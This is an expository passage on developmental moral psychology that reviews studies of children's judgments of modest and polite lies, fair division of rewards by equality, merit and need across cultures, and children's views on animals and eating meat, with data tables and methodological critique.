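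*When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) complicates the idea that modesty simply outranks honesty for Chinese children. The study tested 97 children aged 5 to 11 and 49 university students in a Chinese city. In one story, two pupils each get two of four answers right while their classmates get all four. One pupil reports their score truthfully, and the other claims to have gotten all four right. In the next story, the two pupils have the same score but their classmates get none right. One pupil again tells the truth, and the other claims to have gotten none right. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose each answer.

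| Answer | Boastful lie: children | Boastful lie: adults | Modest lie: children | Modest lie: adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The liar did not tell the truth | 99 | 88 | 86 | 82 |
| The truth-teller deserves more praise | 99 | 88 | 69 | 51 |
| People would like the truth-teller more | 99 | 82 | 64 | 37 |

Most of the children still preferred the truth-teller when the lie was modest, while the adults showed no reliable preference in whom they would praise or whom they liked. Both children and adults favored the truth-teller overall on other questions, such as which pupil was warmer and which they would rather learn from. A second sample, who heard only about the modest lie, gave similar results.

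These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. A child who rates each statement separately can give a modest lie one red star and the truth two. Ma and colleagues made participants choose between the two pupils, and they asked about test scores rather than good deeds. Their results also don't conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, because someone forced to choose can agree that the modest pupil "did not tell the truth" without thinking that he told a lie.

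Participants who recognized that the modest liar was the more modest pupil had a weaker preference for the truth-teller. Ninety percent of the adults recognized this, but only 56 percent of the children did. Among children who did not recognize it, older ones generally preferred the truth-teller more strongly than younger ones did, while age made no clear difference among the rest. This suggests that Chinese children may come to view modest lies more favorably largely because more of them learn to see such lies as modest. Third graders in mainland China, for example, read a parable about boasting in their official textbook.

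If so, the apparent change in priorities is partly a change in understanding. The children may have admired modesty all along without realizing that it could include understating one's score. But only 42 percent of them said they knew what "modesty" meant. A child who didn't know the word may have thought "modest" sounded like praise and picked the pupil she already liked. Her preference would then explain her answer, rather than the other way around.

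Lo and Fu compared Chinese, Euro-Canadian and Chinese-Canadian participants. They found that the Chinese-Canadians' values varied considerably, falling between the collective values of the older Chinese participants and the individualistic values of the Euro-Canadians. This fits the view that children learn priorities from the people around them, but it does not show what each group would call a lie.

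### Polite lies and lies that help

Lies told out of modesty are a special case because the liar gives up some credit. Polite lies, such as telling an aunt that you like her present when you don't, are common in most places, and children seem to treat them leniently from early on. In 1999, Kay Bussey reported in *Children's categorization and evaluation of different types of lies and truths* that 72 children aged four, eight and eleven all thought lying was worse than telling the truth. They judged antisocial lies most severely and white lies least severely. The four-year-olds were less accurate than the older children at classifying statements as lies or truths.

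So children can excuse a lie while still calling it a lie, and older children seem to do this more often. McGill University's *The truth about lying?* (2016) describes research by Victoria Talwar, who found that children's judgments of both lies and truths depend increasingly on whether they think someone will come to harm. Younger children are more likely to treat lies as simply bad and truths as simply good. A child who at first thinks lying is always wrong may stay committed to honesty but come to make an exception for lies that spare someone's feelings.

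A good purpose may also affect whether younger children call a false statement a lie. Kang and colleagues showed 96 Chinese four- and five-year-olds videos of a rabbit puppet that hides a reward in one of two boxes and points another rabbit to the wrong one. In one version, the first rabbit keeps the reward if the other guesses wrong, while in the other, a wrong guess wins a reward for both. The children were more likely to call the false answer the truth when both rabbits benefited, and judged it more favorably. They may have taken "the truth" to mean the right answer to give, since the second rabbit could win only by following the false answer.

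This looks like what Wandrey and colleagues propose for American children, who seem to begin by attaching "truth" to whatever is good. The Chinese adults who would not call a modest denial a lie may have had a more sophisticated reason, but their choice of word has a similar effect. An adult who doesn't count Alex's denial as a lie can approve of it without making an exception to the rule that lying is wrong, whereas a Canadian adult who approves of it has to make one.

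## Fairness: equal shares, merit and need

Children who judge a modest lie have to weigh honesty against modesty, and children who divide things among other people have to weigh principles that can each be defended as fair. Under equality, everyone gets the same amount. Under merit, people who contribute more get more, and under need, people who have too little get more. Researchers often call an unequal division "equity" when merit or need justifies it.

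### Ten stickers and two children

Suppose a teacher gives Maya and Leo ten stickers to share for washing the classroom tables. Maya washed four tables and Leo washed one. Each is making a poster that takes eight stickers. Maya already has six, and Leo has none.

| Principle | Maya gets | Leo gets | Maya's total | Leo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Merit, by tables washed | 8 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
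| Merit, by time spent | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Need | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third row assumes that both children scrubbed for twenty minutes, but Maya got more done because dried glue covered Leo's table. Somebody who learns about the glue might change the split from eight and two to five and five without changing their mind about merit.

Equality is ambiguous too. Giving each child five stickers makes the new shares equal but leaves Maya with more than twice as many as Leo. Giving Leo eight makes their totals equal, so a child who does this may be thinking of Leo's need or may just want equal totals.

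A five-five split of the stickers is even harder to interpret. The child may believe in equal shares or in rewarding time spent. She may also be giving equal weight to tables washed and to need, since the average of eight and two is five. Researchers therefore usually make the two recipients differ in only one way at a time.

### From equal shares to reasons for unequal ones

Piaget, William Damon and others asked children to divide things among characters in stories, and found that their reasoning developed in stages. Preschoolers went by what somebody wanted, and children in the early school years insisted on equal shares. Merit and need began to matter at about age eight to ten. Schmidt, Svetlova and colleagues (2016) describe these stages in *Children's developing understanding of legitimate reasons for allocating resources unequally*.

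Later experiments found each principle in younger children. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes research in which 19-month-olds looked longer when one of two puppets received both items than when each received one. This suggests that they expected equal shares, but not that they thought unequal shares were wrong. By age three or four, children usually prefer equal shares when they divide things between others.

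Three-year-olds can also take work into account. In 2012, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues asked them to divide rewards that could not be split evenly, and the children tended to give the larger portion to the character who had worked harder. When the researchers then asked them to hand out a leftover item, most evened up the shares. They apparently thought that hard work deserved something, but that equality mattered more when an equal division was possible.

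Schmidt and colleagues tested when children begin to put reasons ahead of equality. They gave 72 German children, aged three, five and eight, six pieces of wooden food to divide between two puppets. One puppet said only that the food was "normally quite alright." The other suggested that she could get more, and gave a different reason each time: she alone had cleaned up the room, she alone was very hungry, the two puppets had agreed to play a game in which only her kind got more, or she just wanted it like that.

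The three-year-olds divided the food equally half the time, the five-year-olds 32 percent of the time and the eight-year-olds 15 percent. The five-year-olds favored the puppet who gave a reason in 64 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for the three-year-olds, but the content of the reason made no reliable difference. Only the eight-year-olds gave more weight to work, hunger and the agreed rule than to "I just want it."

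The five-year-olds may not have been responding to reasons at all, because the other puppet showed little interest in the food and giving more to the one who asked would not have disappointed anyone. But when a third puppet gave a single item to the uninterested one, many five-year-olds objected unprompted, and some said this was wrong. Schmidt and colleagues take this as a sign that five-year-olds think a reason can justify an unequal share but can't yet tell a good reason from a bad one. With only 24 children in each age group, the experiment could have missed a small difference in how children responded to the reasons.

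In 2016, Michael Rizzo and Melanie Killen studied past disadvantage by asking children aged three to eight to divide things between a character who had plenty and one who had little. Killen, Elenbaas and Rizzo (2018), in *Young Children's Ability to Recognize and Challenge Unfair Treatment of Others*, report that the three- and four-year-olds gave both characters the same amount, while the five- and six-year-olds gave more to the one who had less. But the youngest children already said it was fair when another child gave more to the character who had less.

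In *Structural explanations lead young children and adults to rectify resource inequalities* (Vasil, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024), five- and six-year-olds gave more to the character who had less but did not rate this division better than an equal one. Only the seven- and eight-year-olds preferred the unequal division both when dividing and when judging.

Older children still divide some things equally, even when one person has worked harder. In another 2016 study, Rizzo and colleagues had children divide either luxuries, which are pleasant to have, or necessities, which people need to avoid harm. Children aged three to five gave the harder worker more in both cases. Those aged six to eight gave the harder worker more luxuries but divided the necessities equally, explaining that someone who went without could come to harm.

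The younger children in this study rewarded work at an age when many of the German children still divided equally, so the exact ages depend on the task. The evidence is better for the broader change. Preschoolers can respond to work and disadvantage under favorable conditions, and by about eight, children can decide which of these matters in a particular case.

### What children say and what they give

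In all these experiments, the child had nothing to gain. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) studied sharing that left children with less for themselves. They gave children at the Boston Museum of Science four scented stickers each. Some children could share their stickers with another child who would come later, and then said how many a different child should have shared with them. Others said how many they themselves should share, and guessed how many a different child had shared with them. In a second study, a new group predicted how many they would share. The table gives the average number of stickers.

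| Question | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many did the child share? | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| How many should I share? | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| How many should the other child have shared? | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| How many did the other child share? | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| How many would I share? | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

Children of every age said that both they and others should share about half of their stickers. The three- and four-year-olds gave away an eighth of theirs, and only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to half. The younger children thought the rule applied to them too, and expecting others to be selfish did not explain why they kept so many.

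A lack of self-control doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The researchers tested self-control with games such as saying "night" when shown a picture of the sun. Children who did better at these games shared slightly more, but only because they were older. The younger children's predictions are stronger evidence, because they correctly expected to keep most of the stickers. Children who meant to share but gave in to temptation should have predicted an equal split.

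Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know the rule and that it matters more to them as they get older. Their evidence is that older children more often cited fairness or kindness when explaining what they had done, and that these explanations accounted for the effect of age. However, the children gave their reasons after sharing. A child who has just kept all four stickers can hardly say that she did it to be fair, so her explanation may reflect her choice without having caused it.

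On this evidence, a child's view of what she should do can stay the same for years while she becomes much more willing to act on it. We should therefore also be cautious about studies in which children divide rewards they want for themselves, because a five-year-old who keeps three stickers out of four may not think this is fair.

### Sharing across cultures

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, studied children's objections to having less than someone else and to having more. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter set out food treats for both children, and one child could accept or refuse the division. If that child refused, neither got anything.

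Some divisions gave each child one treat. Others gave four treats to one child, either the one deciding or the partner, and one treat to the other. If children refused an unequal division more often than an equal one, the researchers concluded that the children disliked the inequality.

Children in all seven societies came to refuse a smaller share than another child got. American and Canadian children did so by the ages of four to six, but Mexican children only by about ten. Children in just three of the societies, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to refuse a larger share, and they did so several years later.

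Refusing to have less than a partner is weak evidence of a belief in fairness. The child gives up one treat and the partner loses four, so the refusal may reflect spite or a wish not to fall behind a rival. Earlier research with young American children had found evidence of spite. In Mexico, the researchers tested children from a Maya village of about 500 people. Many of them knew their partners, and the researchers suggest that these children may have felt less competitive.

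Refusing to have more seems better evidence of fairness because the child gives up four treats, but it also deprives the partner of his only treat. A child in Peru who accepts the four treats may be selfish, or she may think it unkind to leave them both with nothing. The game tests whether children care more about equality than about everybody having something, and people who care about fairness can disagree about which matters more.

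Blake and colleagues suggest several reasons why children in only three societies refused to have more than a peer. Western societies may teach norms of equality more forcefully, or children there may worry more about their reputation with their peers. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on these norms. Blake and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they note that children in the other four societies may start refusing later, as adolescents or adults.

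Even in Western countries, the age at which children start to refuse an advantage is uncertain. Earlier research put it at about eight, but Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found that Finnish children as young as five preferred to throw something away rather than keep an unfairly large share of it.

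A later analysis, *Computational Signatures of Inequity Aversion in Children Across Seven Societies*, applied a mathematical model of decision-making to the choices of 807 children who played the game. The model separates how strongly a child prefers one option from how quickly or habitually the child responds. The societies differed mainly in the preference, which helps rule out the possibility that their choices differed only because some children answered faster or tended to press the same response. The model can't show whether the preference came from a belief about fairness or from concern about what the partner would think.

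*Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello, 2015) studied merit by having pairs of children earn sweets together. The 155 children, aged 4 to 11, came from a German suburb and two small African communities, the Haiǁom of Namibia and the Samburu of Kenya. The Haiǁom live partly by gathering food and discourage people from accumulating more than others. The Samburu keep livestock, and their elders control most of the wealth and make many of the decisions.

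Pairs of children fished for cubes with magnetic rods, and each pair earned twelve sweets for twelve cubes. In one version, each child caught six. In another, one child caught nine and the other three. In a third, an experimenter caught all the cubes and assigned nine to one child and three to the other. The researchers then left the children alone to divide the sweets.

| Result | German | Haiǁom | Samburu |
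|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who divided equally after catching six each | 24 of 26 | 14 of 21 | 6 of 27 |
| Median number of sweets for the child who caught nine | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Pairs in which the child who caught nine got over half | 63% | 68% | 46% |
| Pairs in which the child assigned nine got over half | 32% | 38% | 31% |

German and Haiǁom children both gave more sweets to the child with the larger catch, but only when that child had earned it. In just over half the German pairs, the child who had caught nine cubes took exactly nine sweets. The Haiǁom children usually gave the better fisher a little extra and stayed closer to an equal split. Samburu pairs often divided the sweets very unequally, but not in favor of the child who had caught more.

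Schäfer and colleagues propose that matching rewards to work matters most among people who may never meet again, because neighbors who share all their lives can even out unequal shares later. The Samburu children may also have had little practice at dividing things, because their elders usually do it. Both explanations are plausible, but each rests on one community, and the researchers recorded what the children took without asking what they thought was fair. A Samburu child who kept all twelve sweets might have said, like the Boston preschoolers, that he should have shared.

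The researchers in this experiment had made some of the cubes less magnetic, so the child with three cubes had been unlucky, not slow or clumsy. The German children who divided the sweets nine and three presumably didn't know this. If they had known, the same belief in merit might have led them to divide the sweets equally. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not separate effort from skill, and that communities may disagree about which deserves a reward.

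The largest of the three comparisons, *The development of children's preferences for equality and equity* (Huppert, Cowell and colleagues, 2019), avoided self-interest by asking 2,163 children aged 4 to 11 to divide four candies between two other children. In one case, one recipient had lots of candies and the other had hardly any. In another, one had done all of their work and the other had played all day. In the last, one had a leg in a cast.

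In all thirteen countries, younger children tended to divide the candies equally and older children tended to favor one recipient. The researchers compared the countries by individualism score, which ranged from 12 for Cuba to 91 for the United States. Children in the more individualistic countries gave more to the recipient who had few candies or had worked hard, while children in the more collectivist countries gave more to the injured child. The researchers had expected children in more individualistic countries to divide less equally in general, so the result for the injured child suggests that culture affects which reasons children find persuasive as well as how readily they depart from equality.

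The study included thousands of children, but each country has only one score, so there are only thirteen data points for comparing cultures. The children all lived in cities, and the countries also differ in wealth, schooling and much else. The case of the child with few candies is ambiguous in the same way as Leo's stickers, because giving that child more brings the totals closer together. Children who gave less to the one who had played all day may have been punishing laziness instead of rewarding work.

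### Whether unfair sharing is a moral wrong

Social domain theorists count fairness as part of morality, alongside harm and rights. If children do too, they should judge a child who takes too much chalk more like one who hits than like one who wears pajamas to school. Meltem Yucel and colleagues tested this in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm* (2022).

The children in the first study did not show the usual difference between moral and conventional offenses, so the researchers improved the design and tested 94 more children. The four-year-olds thought unfair sharing was about as serious as a breach of convention and less serious than hitting. The six- and eight-year-olds placed it between the two. When the researchers asked which group of offenses unfair sharing belonged with, most six-year-olds put it with the moral ones, but the four- and eight-year-olds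 showed no clear pattern.

Young children may rate unfairness as less serious than moral offenses because they don't notice the harm. A child who gets less chalk isn't physically hurt and may not cry. Yucel's *No fair!*, a summary of a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment with 66 four-year-olds that made the harm more obvious for half of them. These children judged unfairness more severely than the others did and no longer rated it as less serious than the moral offenses. But they did not reliably rate the moral offenses as worse than the conventional ones either, so it is unclear whether they saw unfairness as moral or conventional. Adults in a similar experiment placed unfairness between the two kinds whether or not the harm was obvious.

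In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) tried emphasizing merit instead. They showed videos to 62 American four-year-olds. Half the four-year-olds heard only that one child had taken more chalk than another. The rest first heard that the two had helped equally to carry the chalk outside. The researchers expected this to make the unfairness seem worse, but the two groups gave it almost identical ratings. Both groups thought it was about as bad as breaking a convention and less bad than hitting, pushing or tearing up a picture.

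This may not show that merit is unimportant to four-year-olds. Both children had done the same work, so merit and equality implied the same division, and anyone who already favored equal shares learned little from hearing about the work. A story in which one child carried all the chalk and the other took half would put the two principles in conflict.

Ratings of seriousness are also a poor guide to whether a judgment is moral, especially here, where taking extra chalk is a small offense and the victim always had some left. Yucel and colleagues also asked about authority, but only among the children who had not heard about merit. When one of these children called an act bad, the researchers asked whether it would be okay if the teacher allowed it.

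The children said unfair sharing would still not be okay in 68 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for standard moral offenses and 64 percent for standard conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas to school. Because the children didn't distinguish between the two standard types, their answers can't show whether they saw unfair sharing as a moral or a conventional offense.

Yucel and colleagues consider two interpretations. Fairness may start out closer to convention and become a moral concern as children learn more about harm, need and what people deserve. Or it may remain a separate kind of concern throughout life, more or less moral depending on the stakes and on how visible the harm is. The adults' ratings fit the second interpretation slightly better, but the evidence consists mostly of Americans' ratings of minor offenses. It is good reason to stop assuming that children see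 unfairness as a kind of harm, though it does little to show that they see it as a breach of etiquette.

### Why one child has less

Children often see an inequality without knowing what caused it. Suppose pupils at one school do much better on tests than pupils at another, and an observer has new books to give out. It seems fair to send more books to the lower-scoring school if it gets less money, but less so if its pupils don't try.

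Vasil and colleagues explained an existing inequality to 201 children aged three to six, citing either lasting outside constraints or effort. The children gave more to those who had less when the explanation was outside constraints, but not when it was effort. Their judgments of how other people divided things followed the same pattern. Among 201 adults, many corrected the inequality even when given no explanation. Hearing about outside constraints strengthened this tendency, and hearing about effort reversed it.

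Preschoolers in earlier studies had usually divided things equally or given more to those who already had more, apparently because they didn't yet see why anyone should make up for a disadvantage. Vasil and colleagues suspected that the children lacked an explanation that would justify doing so. A single explanation changed how they divided things, which would be hard to explain if they lacked the principle itself. This is some of the best evidence that beliefs about facts affect what children call fair, though some of the children may have taken the explanation as a hint about what the adult wanted.

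The explanation may need to describe a lasting cause. Vasil and colleagues give the example of an animal shelter volunteer who happens to give more treats to dogs than to cats. If other volunteers are just as likely to favor cats, the difference will even out, but if everyone neglects the cats, someone needs to step in. In a 2020 study by Rizzo and colleagues, children aged three to eight learned that a person had favored one group, for example by giving girls more prizes than boys. The children corrected this inequality somewhat more often than one explained by merit, but most still divided equally. The youngest expected the person to divide things equally next time, so they may have seen little to correct.

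Children may give more to a disadvantaged group because they expect it to keep getting less, rather than to make up for the past. These are different ideas of fairness, and a story about lasting poverty gives children a reason to act on either.

Children's judgments of an inequality also depend on whether they benefit from it. Rizzo and Killen (2020), in *Children's evaluations of individually and structurally based inequalities*, placed children on the winning or losing side of an inequality based on either bias or merit. On the winning side, older children were more likely than younger ones to correct the inequality and to say that continuing it was unfair. Most children on both sides nevertheless divided equally, whether they had heard that the cause was bias or merit. A six-year-old who has benefited from bias may know that bias was the cause and still be slow to call the inequality unfair.

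Older children come up with their own explanations for inequality. In 2017, Laura Elenbaas and Killen asked ten- and eleven-year-olds why the schools or hospitals serving one racial group had more than those serving another. Children who mentioned money or unequal treatment found the inequality less acceptable than did those who said the groups had different needs. *The developmental origins and behavioral consequences of attributions for inequality* (Gonzalez, Macchia and Whillans, 2022) reports that both children and adults who blame inequality on individuals tend to support it more and give less equitably.

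These are correlations, so the influence could run in either direction. A child who already dislikes the inequality may look for someone to blame, while one who is comfortable with it may assume the other group needs less. The experiments with preschoolers are more convincing because the researchers decided which explanation each child heard.

### One value or a changed idea of fairness

Killen and Dahl (2021), in *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, give an example of a principle that stays fixed when the facts are revised. Someone says that Mary should earn more than Martin because she worked harder, then learns that they worked equally hard and says they should earn the same. Both judgments apply the principle that pay should reward work. Killen and Dahl think that much moral change, in children and in societies, happens as people learn more about the conditions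 in which their principles apply.

This suggests that children have one value of fairness throughout, which Aristotle expressed as treating like cases alike and unlike cases differently. A three-year-old who knows nothing about two puppets divides the food between them equally. An older child notices that one puppet is hungry or did all the work. If this is all that changes, then once younger children understand the same facts, they should divide things as older children do. The preschoolers who heard about outside constraints did so to some extent.

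The five-year-olds in the German experiment heard that one puppet had cleaned the room and, on another occasion, that a puppet just wanted more. They treated both as reasons for a larger share. The eight-year-olds heard the same words but treated them differently, apparently because they had a different view of which facts make a larger share fair.

Aristotle's formula can't settle the matter, because it fits every division of Maya and Leo's stickers. Someone who gives Maya eight stickers thinks the relevant difference is how many tables each child washed, and someone who gives her two thinks it is how many stickers each still needs. A child could keep a value this general through almost any change in her judgments. What she values depends on which differences she counts as relevant and how much weight she gives them.

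A defender of the single value could answer that young children misjudge the facts in less obvious ways. A five-year-old may assume that anyone who asks for more needs it, and in her experience this may often be true. By eight she has met more people who ask for things they don't need. A researcher could check this by asking the five-year-old whether the puppet that just wants more is hungry. If she says no and still gives it the larger share, she has not confused wanting with needing.

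Young children seem to have separate ideas of equality, merit and need from early on, though they usually favor equality. Three- and four-year-olds already said it was fair when another child gave more to the character who had less, and three-year-olds gave the bigger reward to the harder worker. The opposite view, that children acquire a new concept of fairness, therefore also faces a difficulty. If "fair" at first meant only "the same for everyone," young children should find the idea of a fair but unequal division contradictory. Fairness doesn't look like the case of weight and density, where many children seemed to have only one idea.

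Most plausibly, then, children both learn facts and change their priorities. Information about causes can alter how a preschooler divides things within minutes, which is too fast for her to have acquired a new value. But information alone doesn't easily explain why eight-year-olds reject "I just want it," or why German children reward a catch of nine cubes in full while Haiǁom children reward it only a little. If Maya's classmates learn about the glue on Leo's table, those who wanted to reward work may agree to five stickers each. But a classmate who wanted Leo to have eight because he has none can accept the same facts and still disagree.

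## Animals, meat and who can be wronged

Maya and Leo's classmates may disagree about how to divide ten stickers, but they agree that both children deserve a fair share. Children also have to work out who else deserves moral consideration. Many parents teach a child to be kind to animals and also serve her ham. If she doesn't know that ham comes from a pig, she has no conflict to resolve. Once she finds out, she might give up ham because she cares about pigs, or she might change her values by caring less about pigs and keep eating it.

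Many adults live with the same conflict, which psychologists call the meat paradox: they believe that people shouldn't harm animals, and they eat them.

### What children know about meat

In *Children are unsuspecting meat eaters*, Hahn, Gillogly and Bradford (2021) tested 176 children aged four to seven in the southeastern United States. The children sorted pictures of 13 foods into two boxes, one for foods that come from animals and one for foods that come from plants. Forty-one percent put bacon in the plant box, and between 36 and 40 percent did the same with hot dogs, chicken nuggets and hamburgers.

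The younger children seem to have lacked a belief about where meat comes from, rather than holding a false one. With only two boxes, a child who guesses will be right half the time, so the 41 percent who classed bacon as a plant didn't necessarily all believe it was one. The four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance on any of the meats. The six- and seven-year-olds beat chance on everything except French fries, which 47 percent of all the children classed as coming from animals.

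In a second game, the children fed pictures of things that are "OK to eat" to a plastic mouth and threw the rest into a trash bin. Seventy-seven percent threw away the cow, 73 percent the pig, 66 percent the chicken and 33 percent the fish. Even the six- and seven-year-olds threw away the cow and the pig more often than chance.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that children may be biased against treating animals as food. But the experimenter told the children that the mouth was for "things that people eat," so a child could throw away the cow because she doesn't know that people eat cows, without thinking that eating them is wrong. Nearly all the children threw away the sand too, presumably for non-moral reasons.

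A child who knows that bacon comes from a pig also has to learn that the pig died. Milk comes from an animal too, but milking a cow doesn't kill it. In earlier interviews that Hahn and colleagues cite, some children between kindergarten and third grade did not know that meat is the flesh of dead animals, and others thought the animals had died naturally. In an Australian study, many parents, especially in cities, said they avoided talking to their children about where meat comes from.

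### A person or a hundred dogs

Learning that someone killed the pig will trouble a child only if the pig matters to her. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) measured how much animals matter to children. They asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats. Nobody aboard could swim, and participants could save only one boat or say that it was too hard to decide. The table gives the percentage who chose each boat when each carried one passenger.

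| Passengers | Children: save the person | Children: save the animal | Adults: save the person | Adults: save the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one dog | 35 | 28 | 85 | 8 |
| One person, one pig | 57 | 18 | 93 | 3 |

When the choice was between one person and 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs and 61 percent of the adults saved the person. The pattern remained when the researchers left out those who had saved ten plates instead of a person, so the children were not just picking the bigger number.

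In a second study, 61 children and 64 adults said which boat "Mr. X," who always does the right thing, would save. The results were similar, so the children's choices probably reflect what they think is right as well as what they would prefer, including any liking for dogs.

When Wilks and Caviola asked children and adults how smart humans, dogs and pigs are, and how much they can feel pain, sadness and fear, the two groups gave similar answers. They disagreed about whom to save, but adults' preference for people apparently didn't come from knowing more about human and animal minds. Adults may have had other facts in mind, such as how long a person can expect to live or how many people would grieve, but the researchers did not ask about those.

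In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used a story to try to hold the facts constant. In it, a magical snowfall long ago made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less so, and their descendants are still that way. All of them feel pain and emotion equally. They then used the sinking boats to test for speciesism, giving a being more or less moral weight purely because of its species. They tested 58 American and 94 Spanish children aged six to ten, and 64 American and 91 Spanish adults. In the table, −1 would mean that everyone saved the person and 1 that everyone saved the monkey.

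| Choice | American children | American adults | Spanish children | Spanish adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or equally smart monkey | −0.14 | −0.62 | −0.18 | −0.60 |
| Less smart person or equally limited monkey | 0.03 | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.56 |
| Smart person or monkey smarter than any person | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.09 |

Adults favored the person even when the monkey was just as intelligent and could suffer just as much. Children favored the person much less, and they tended to save the monkey that was smarter than any person. This is fairly good evidence that adults and children give different weight to being human, and that their beliefs about animals' minds don't explain the difference.

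An average near zero could also come from children who found the choice confusing or didn't like to favor anyone. When the Spanish participants chose between saving one smart person and five less smart people, the adults tended to save the five, but the children showed no reliable preference. The age difference also became unreliable when the choice was between one person and five monkeys. Still, the children can't have been choosing at random throughout, since they clearly favored the exceptionally smart monkey.

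The timing of the change is uncertain. Wilks and Caviola expected older children to favor humans more, but found no clear trend between ages five and nine. Caviola and colleagues, however, cite research in which five-year-olds tended to place more animals at the center of their moral concern, and ten-year-olds more humans. They also report that Polish children favored humans less than Polish adults did (Paruzel-Czachura, 2024). All these studies were done in Western countries, and Caviola and colleagues caution that attitudes could develop very differently elsewhere.

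### What people owe a pig

The boat scenario includes a pig but does not involve eating it. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, asked more directly about farm animals and meat. They surveyed 479 people in Britain: 119 children with an average age of ten, 181 young adults and 179 older adults. Participants rated how well humans should treat various animals, from 1 (not well at all) to 5 (extremely well), and how okay it is to eat animals or animal products such as eggs and milk, from 1 (really not okay) to 6 (really okay).

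| Question | Children, about 9–11 | Young adults, 18–21 | Adults, 29–59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well should humans treat dogs? | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How well should humans treat pigs? | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How well should humans treat other humans? | 4.47 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| How okay is it to eat animals? | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |
| How okay is it to eat eggs, milk or cheese? | 4.69 | 5.03 | 5.08 |

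All three groups largely agreed on how well dogs should be treated, but the children set a higher standard for pigs than the adults did. The children already ranked pigs slightly below dogs, though level with people. The age groups differed most over an animal that people in Britain eat, so adults have evidently not become less concerned about animals in general.

Ten-year-olds find eating animals much less acceptable than eating eggs or cheese, so most of them probably know something about where meat comes from. Yet 87 percent of these children ate both meat and fish. Their average answer about eating animals was near the middle of the scale, which suggests they had doubts about it but did not condemn it.

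The researchers also asked participants to sort a picture of a pig, cow or chicken as "food," "pet" or "object." Among those who chose food or pet, 51 percent of children chose food, compared with 67 percent of young adults and 80 percent of older adults. Adults who chose food tended to think that pigs deserved worse treatment and eating animals was more acceptable.

McGuire and colleagues' data support less clearly than they suggest their conclusion that children have not yet connected the label "food" with how an animal should be treated. The correlation between choosing "food" and the treatment of pigs was −0.16 among adults and −0.18 among children. The children's correlation was not statistically significant, but there were far fewer children than adults. The label did seem unrelated to the children's views on eating meat.

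*Age-related differences in reasoning about the acceptability of eating animals*, by McGuire, Fry and colleagues (2022), examines the reasons the same 479 people gave. In a University of Exeter summary of the research, McGuire suggests that people learn about food production in adolescence and respond by thinking that humans rank above animals and that meat is necessary for survival. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because a pandemic lockdown prevented the researchers from testing any adolescents.

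### Children who give up meat

Some children change their diet because of what they learn. In *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, Hussar and Harris (2009) interviewed 16 American children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians although their families ate meat. The study compared these children with 16 vegetarians from vegetarian families and 16 children who ate meat. Each child named a kind of meat they didn't eat and explained why.

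All 16 of the children who had chosen vegetarianism for themselves mentioned the killing or suffering of animals, as did seven of the children from vegetarian families. None of the meat eaters did. They talked about taste and health. Children as young as six can therefore reject something their parents do every day and give a moral reason for it. This is further evidence against the idea that children at first understand "wrong" to mean only "forbidden."

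But these children did not condemn other people for eating meat. The researchers showed all three groups story cards about a child who stole a quarter, ate salad with his fingers, colored with a purple crayon or ate a roast beef sandwich. The vegetarians judged eating the sandwich about as acceptable as using the crayon, whether or not the school had rules. *Why Do Young Children Choose to Become Vegetarians* (Anderson, 2006) describes a ten-year-old who also thought eating meat was wrong for her but not for everyone.

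This is puzzling, because a pig suffers just as much whoever eats it. Hussar and Harris considered whether the children were making allowances for meat eaters' factual beliefs, such as the belief that animals are meant for eating. But the children never mentioned such beliefs. Vegetarian children from vegetarian families were just as tolerant, so the children weren't only protecting their parents.

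A second study, with 55 children, tested whether they cared about commitments. One character had given up meat for moral reasons, another had given it up for personal reasons, and a third had never given it up. All three groups of children thought it was very bad if the first character ate meat, bad if the second did, and OK if the third did. The children who had chosen to be vegetarian thought it would be as bad to eat meat themselves as it was for the first character to eat it.

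Hussar and Harris conclude that some moral offenses may be wrong only for a person who has made a moral commitment. If so, the children's judgment does not fit Turiel's account, in which a moral offense is wrong for everybody. But the children may have held a more general moral view that the interview did not reveal. The researchers asked whether it was OK to eat meat, not whether it was OK to kill animals for it. A child could easily answer these questions differently, since the animal is already dead when someone eats its meat.

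In interviews afterward, the children who had raised concerns about animal welfare said they hadn't seen how farmers raise and slaughter animals but had heard about it, particularly from other children. One said that animals "have a right to live," which is a moral belief, and another said that farmers treat caged animals poorly, which is largely a factual one. The interviews can't show whether learning such facts gave these children a new value or a reason to act on one they already had.

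### After finding out

Suppose a girl who is fond of pigs learns how they become ham. She could respond in at least four ways:

1. She could stop eating ham.
2. She could reclassify pigs as food, so that they no longer seem to be the kind of animal she is fond of.
3. She could decide that pigs matter less than she had thought.
4. She could go on caring about pigs and eating ham, and live with the conflict.

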